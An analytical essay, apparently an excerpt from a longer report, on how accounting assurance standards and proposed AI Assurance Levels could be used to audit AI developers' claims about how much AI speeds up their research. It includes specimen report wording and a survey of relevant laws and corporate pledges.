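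In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out a list of checks and reports the results. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, only the parties who agreed on the checks may use the report. According to Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, the AICPA's newer standard lets practitioners help design the checks and issue reports for general use, so a developer could publish one. A report whose findings are all correct could still mislead if the developer chose the checks selectively, for example by asking for a recalculation of its average but no interviews with respondents.

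Normally the company states a figure first and the practitioner reports on it. The AICPA also allows direct examinations, in which the practitioner measures the subject without a prior statement from the company. According to MNCPA, the Minnesota accountants' society, the AICPA had in mind new or complex non-financial subjects that companies find it hard to make statements about. METR's assessment of Anthropic resembles a direct examination because METR produced its own estimate, but METR did not use criteria that both sides had agreed on and published.

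South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, has published what may be the closest template. Its *Illustrative assurance practitioner's report on selected key performance indicators* covers indicators that a company defines for itself in a sustainability report, and the practitioner has to assess whether the company's criteria are suitable. IRBA also has a version for reasonable assurance. A developer could list its speedup among such indicators, though speedup is much harder to define than the number of workplace injuries.

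### Reporting on a hypothetical figure

Accountants already report on pro forma figures, which show what a company's results would have been if a transaction had happened earlier. Suppose a company earned 50 million in 2025 and bought a smaller business in March 2026. The smaller business earned 12 million in 2025, and the buyer borrowed 80 million at 5% to pay for it, so it owes 4 million a year in interest. The buyer's pro forma profit for 2025, before tax, is 50 + 12 − 4 = 58 million, as if it had bought the business at the start of that year.

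The IAASB's *ISAE 3420* (2011) applies to such figures in prospectuses. Each adjustment must follow directly from the purchase, have factual support, and fit the company's accounting policies. The 12 million comes from the smaller business's accounts and the 4 million from the loan contract. If managers wanted to add the 6 million they hope to save by closing an office, the practitioner would probably object, because the saving depends on what the managers do later.

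The practitioner gives reasonable assurance, but only on whether the company compiled the figure properly under its criteria. In the IAASB's example report, the practitioner gives no assurance that the actual outcome "would have been as presented". Nobody knows whether the combined company would have earned 58 million, since customers might have left or managers might have quarrelled.

A practitioner could borrow this wording for a speedup figure. Suppose research staff worked 240,000 hours last quarter and the speedup estimated from a survey was 2. The company could report the 240,000 recorded hours, an adjustment of another 240,000, and a total of 480,000 hours for the same work without AI. The practitioner would confirm that the company had followed its method and disclaim any assurance that the work would have taken 480,000 hours.

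But the adjustment in this example is as large as the recorded figure, while the net adjustment for the purchase was 8 million on a profit of 50 million. The example's adjustment also rests on opinions rather than accounts or contracts, so it would probably fail the test of factual support. An adjustment based on a randomized trial would be more likely to pass.

The two figures also have different uses. A pro forma profit is only meant to illustrate a transaction, and investors can see the actual profit in the next column. A speedup figure can determine whether a developer has to strengthen its safeguards, so people need to know whether the figure is roughly true. A report that gives no assurance on that point would still be useful, because it would catch miscounted answers and undisclosed exclusions, but it wouldn't settle whether a developer has crossed a threshold.

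### Estimates in sustainability reports

Companies' sustainability reports contain many uncertain figures, such as emissions by suppliers and plans for 2040. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2024) applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The board's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the evidence needed for estimates and forward-looking information among the challenges the standard addresses.

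ACCA, a global accountancy body, says practitioners must first determine whether information can be assured at all. It also warns of an expectation gap, the difference between what readers think assurance means and what it can deliver. ACCA expects this gap to be especially wide for estimates and forecasts, and says practitioners are responsible for explaining the limits of their work. AB magazine's *Get ready for ISSA 5000* notes that targets and transition plans depend on future events that a company may not control.

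ISSA 5000 wouldn't normally apply to a speedup figure, because the figure isn't really sustainability information. But its opening question, whether the information can be assured, is worth asking about each part of the figure. Staff answers to a survey can be assured, but the time a year's research would have taken without AI probably can't be, unless a trial provides some evidence. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its doubling threshold relied partly on expected progress. A practitioner could test whether the company disclosed its assumptions and applied its method consistently, but could not promise that the progress would happen.

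The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) pairs a description of each engagement with report wording that fits it. A standard for speedup figures could do the same, with one specimen report for a survey and another for a trial, so that developers and practitioners wouldn't have to negotiate the wording each time.

### Three conclusions on one survey

Suppose a developer has 500 research staff. On 1 July it writes down its survey criteria, which specify the question, the people it will invite, the rule for excluding answers and the use of the median. In October it asks the invited staff how many times faster AI made their work in the third quarter. It receives 419 answers, excludes 9 and publishes a median of 2.0. A report on agreed-upon procedures might read as follows.

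> We compared the invitations with the payroll and found 6 research staff whom the company had not invited. We applied the exclusion rule of 1 July to all 419 answers and excluded the same 9 as the company had. We recalculated the median of the remaining 410 answers as 2.0. We express no opinion or conclusion on the figure.

The practitioner needs the answers, the payroll and a dated copy of the rule for this work, and could finish it in a few days. The finding about the 6 people is informative, although they could barely change the median. Readers are likely to think that somebody has audited the speedup, especially if the developer's press release calls the figure "independently verified". The IAASB wants reports without assurance to avoid inappropriate use of the words "assurance", "audit" and "review", but a practitioner can't fully control how others describe the report.

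A limited assurance report would have a conclusion like this one.

> Based on the work described above, nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company's median of 2.0 departs in any material respect from its survey criteria of 1 July. We did not examine whether the survey answers are accurate.

For limited assurance, the practitioner would question the people who ran the survey, read earlier drafts of the question, and compare the result across teams and with the previous quarter's. If one team reported 9 and the others about 2, the practitioner would have to find out why. The practitioner would also have to be satisfied that respondents understood the question in roughly the same way, because otherwise the criteria would be unsuitable. Readers may take "nothing came to our attention" to mean there was nothing to find, even though the practitioner may not have looked at most of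 the individual answers.

The strongest conclusion would need evidence from people working without AI.

> In our opinion, the company prepared its median of 2.0, in all material respects, in accordance with its survey criteria of 1 July. In our opinion, its statement that AI made the work in its randomized trial between 1.6 and 2.5 times as fast is fairly stated, in all material respects. We give no assurance about work outside the trial or about the pace of AI progress.

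The first sentence requires the full programme of tests for a survey, including the tool's edit history and interviews with respondents. The second requires a trial. If task times vary as widely as in the earlier example, getting a range of 1.6 to 2.5 around a measured speedup of 2 would take about 320 tasks in the quarter, half of them without AI. If each task takes 8 hours by hand and 4 with AI, the 160 tasks done by hand would use an extra 640 hours, less than 0.3% of the company's 240,000 research hours. A developer that ran no trial could get only the first sentence, followed by a disclaimer like the one for pro forma profits.

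Readers might still mistake the 2.0 for the speedup of AI progress, but by Redwood's formula, staff who work twice as fast speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Readers might also assume that the trial proved the survey right, although the 320 selected tasks may leave out the meetings and long-running projects that fill much of a researcher's week.

If the trial had instead found a speedup of 1.5, with a range of 1.2 to 1.9, the median would still be properly prepared. But the accountants' ethics code, which the IAASB cites in ISAE 3420, forbids practitioners from knowingly being associated with information they believe is materially misleading. Even though "properly prepared" is a narrow conclusion, a practitioner who had seen the trial would have to press the company to publish both results together, and withdraw if it refused.

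### AI Assurance Levels

Outside accounting, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI developers' safety and security. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor uses | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
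| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
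| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

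Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction, but not the speed of research. The auditors could still end up examining research speed, because they would check whether a company follows its own safety policy. To do that at Anthropic, they would have to examine how the company decided whether AI had doubled its pace of progress.

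Higher assurance levels would help most with incomplete or false records. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and would probably have accepted Infinity Q's altered term sheet. At AAL-2 the auditor would rely mainly on direct evidence, such as survey answers read in the survey tool. AAL-2 also includes records of how a company divides its computing power, which would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips.

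Even an AAL-4 audit would not establish how long research would have taken without AI. Brundage and colleagues use the levels to describe how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions. Audits at the lower levels can catch some of a company's mistakes, and those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also address deliberate deception. But a speedup figure can be badly wrong even when the company's records are complete and honest. A report on a speedup figure would therefore need to state how far the signer relied on the company and whether the conclusion covers the arithmetic, the procedure or the accuracy of the figure itself.

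### Accounting firms and technical evaluators

METR has come closest to signing such a report, though none of the work described here is an assurance report in the accountants' sense. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic resembles an AAL-2 audit of a single question, and METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Redwood examined the fourfold survey figure using only public information. In its September post on its 3.1 agent-workdays, OpenAI mentions no outside check, although it says it published its methods partly to help the field move toward shared standards of measurement.

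An accounting firm could give reasonable assurance on the 3.1 figure fairly easily once OpenAI wrote down which agents and staff to include. The firm could add what ISAE 3000 calls an emphasis of matter, a paragraph that directs readers to something important the company has already disclosed. OpenAI's caveat that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its metrics would qualify.

Under ISAE 3000, someone who isn't an accountant can sign the report if they follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' and name those rules in it. METR could in principle qualify, but it would need rules that readers could inspect and probably someone to enforce them.

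Accounting firms have detailed independence rules and a regulator that inspects them, but the company they examine pays them. A firm that also sold an AI developer's products to its own clients would have another reason not to upset the developer. Technical evaluators can avoid client fees, but they need developers' data and no regulator inspects them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, so evaluators are partly writing their own rules, as accountants did for most of the last century.

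The specimen conclusions require different kinds of competence. Accounting firms are good at checking payrolls, logs, samples and exclusions. The inspection record suggests that they are weaker at testing assumptions, and few audit partners have designed a randomized trial or managed AI researchers. METR has done the first and studied the second closely. An accounting firm could hire METR as its expert, but under IAASB standards the practitioner keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, and the report may not suggest otherwise. A partner would then be responsible for a judgment about AI research that he or she may be unable to defend.

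It might be better to split the work into two reports. An accounting firm would give assurance that the company prepared its figure properly, and a technical evaluator would publish its own range for the true speedup, with reasons. Readers could wrongly assume that the accounting firm's assurance also covers the evaluator's range, so each report should state plainly which question it addresses.

Accounting firms also have long experience keeping clients' secrets, which matters because a list of what makes research faster is valuable to rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from company takeovers, where small teams read confidential files on site under strict legal agreements. More narrowly, Redwood Research wants Anthropic to publish any unpublished model it has of how staff productivity affects AI progress, or to let third parties review it privately.

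An assurance report can rest on confidential evidence. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to publish an informative summary of the work, but not the evidence itself, and the criteria have to be available to readers. Under that standard, the redactions in METR's report would therefore matter less than a refusal to show METR the evidence. If a company refuses, practitioners have to qualify or disclaim their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences when the company has no good reason to refuse.

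### Laws, bills and pledges

None of the five recent laws, bills and pledges below on auditing AI developers appears to set criteria for speedup figures. An audit under them would therefore cover such a figure mainly when the developer's safety policy depends on it.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If the auditor has to check whether a developer followed its published safety policy, an audit of Anthropic would cover the doubling threshold and the estimate behind it. A developer whose policy had no such threshold could be audited without anyone asking about its speedup, which could discourage developers from adopting a threshold.

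California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A certifying body could ask how much AI was speeding up a developer's research, but it might not need to know this to certify a model. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. This could make bad auditors easier to identify, but a report on a company's research productivity probably wouldn't count as an audit of an AI system.

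On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It does not require signatories to publish a speedup figure, but a developer that did could ask its new external auditor to report on it.

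The companies' pledges on embedded evaluators may be more useful. In September, Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator can read the survey question before the answers arrive, watch the company apply its exclusions, and choose the tasks for a trial. The evaluator would still need written criteria for judging the figure and the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

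OpenAI's proposal to have CAISI certify assessors would cover these figures more directly than any of the five, because the assessors would evaluate developers' measurements of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They think the most promising figures for this include how companies divide their computing power and what share of their research spending goes to computing power. A practitioner can restrict a report to named readers, so a developer could give a government an assured figure that it didn't want to publish.
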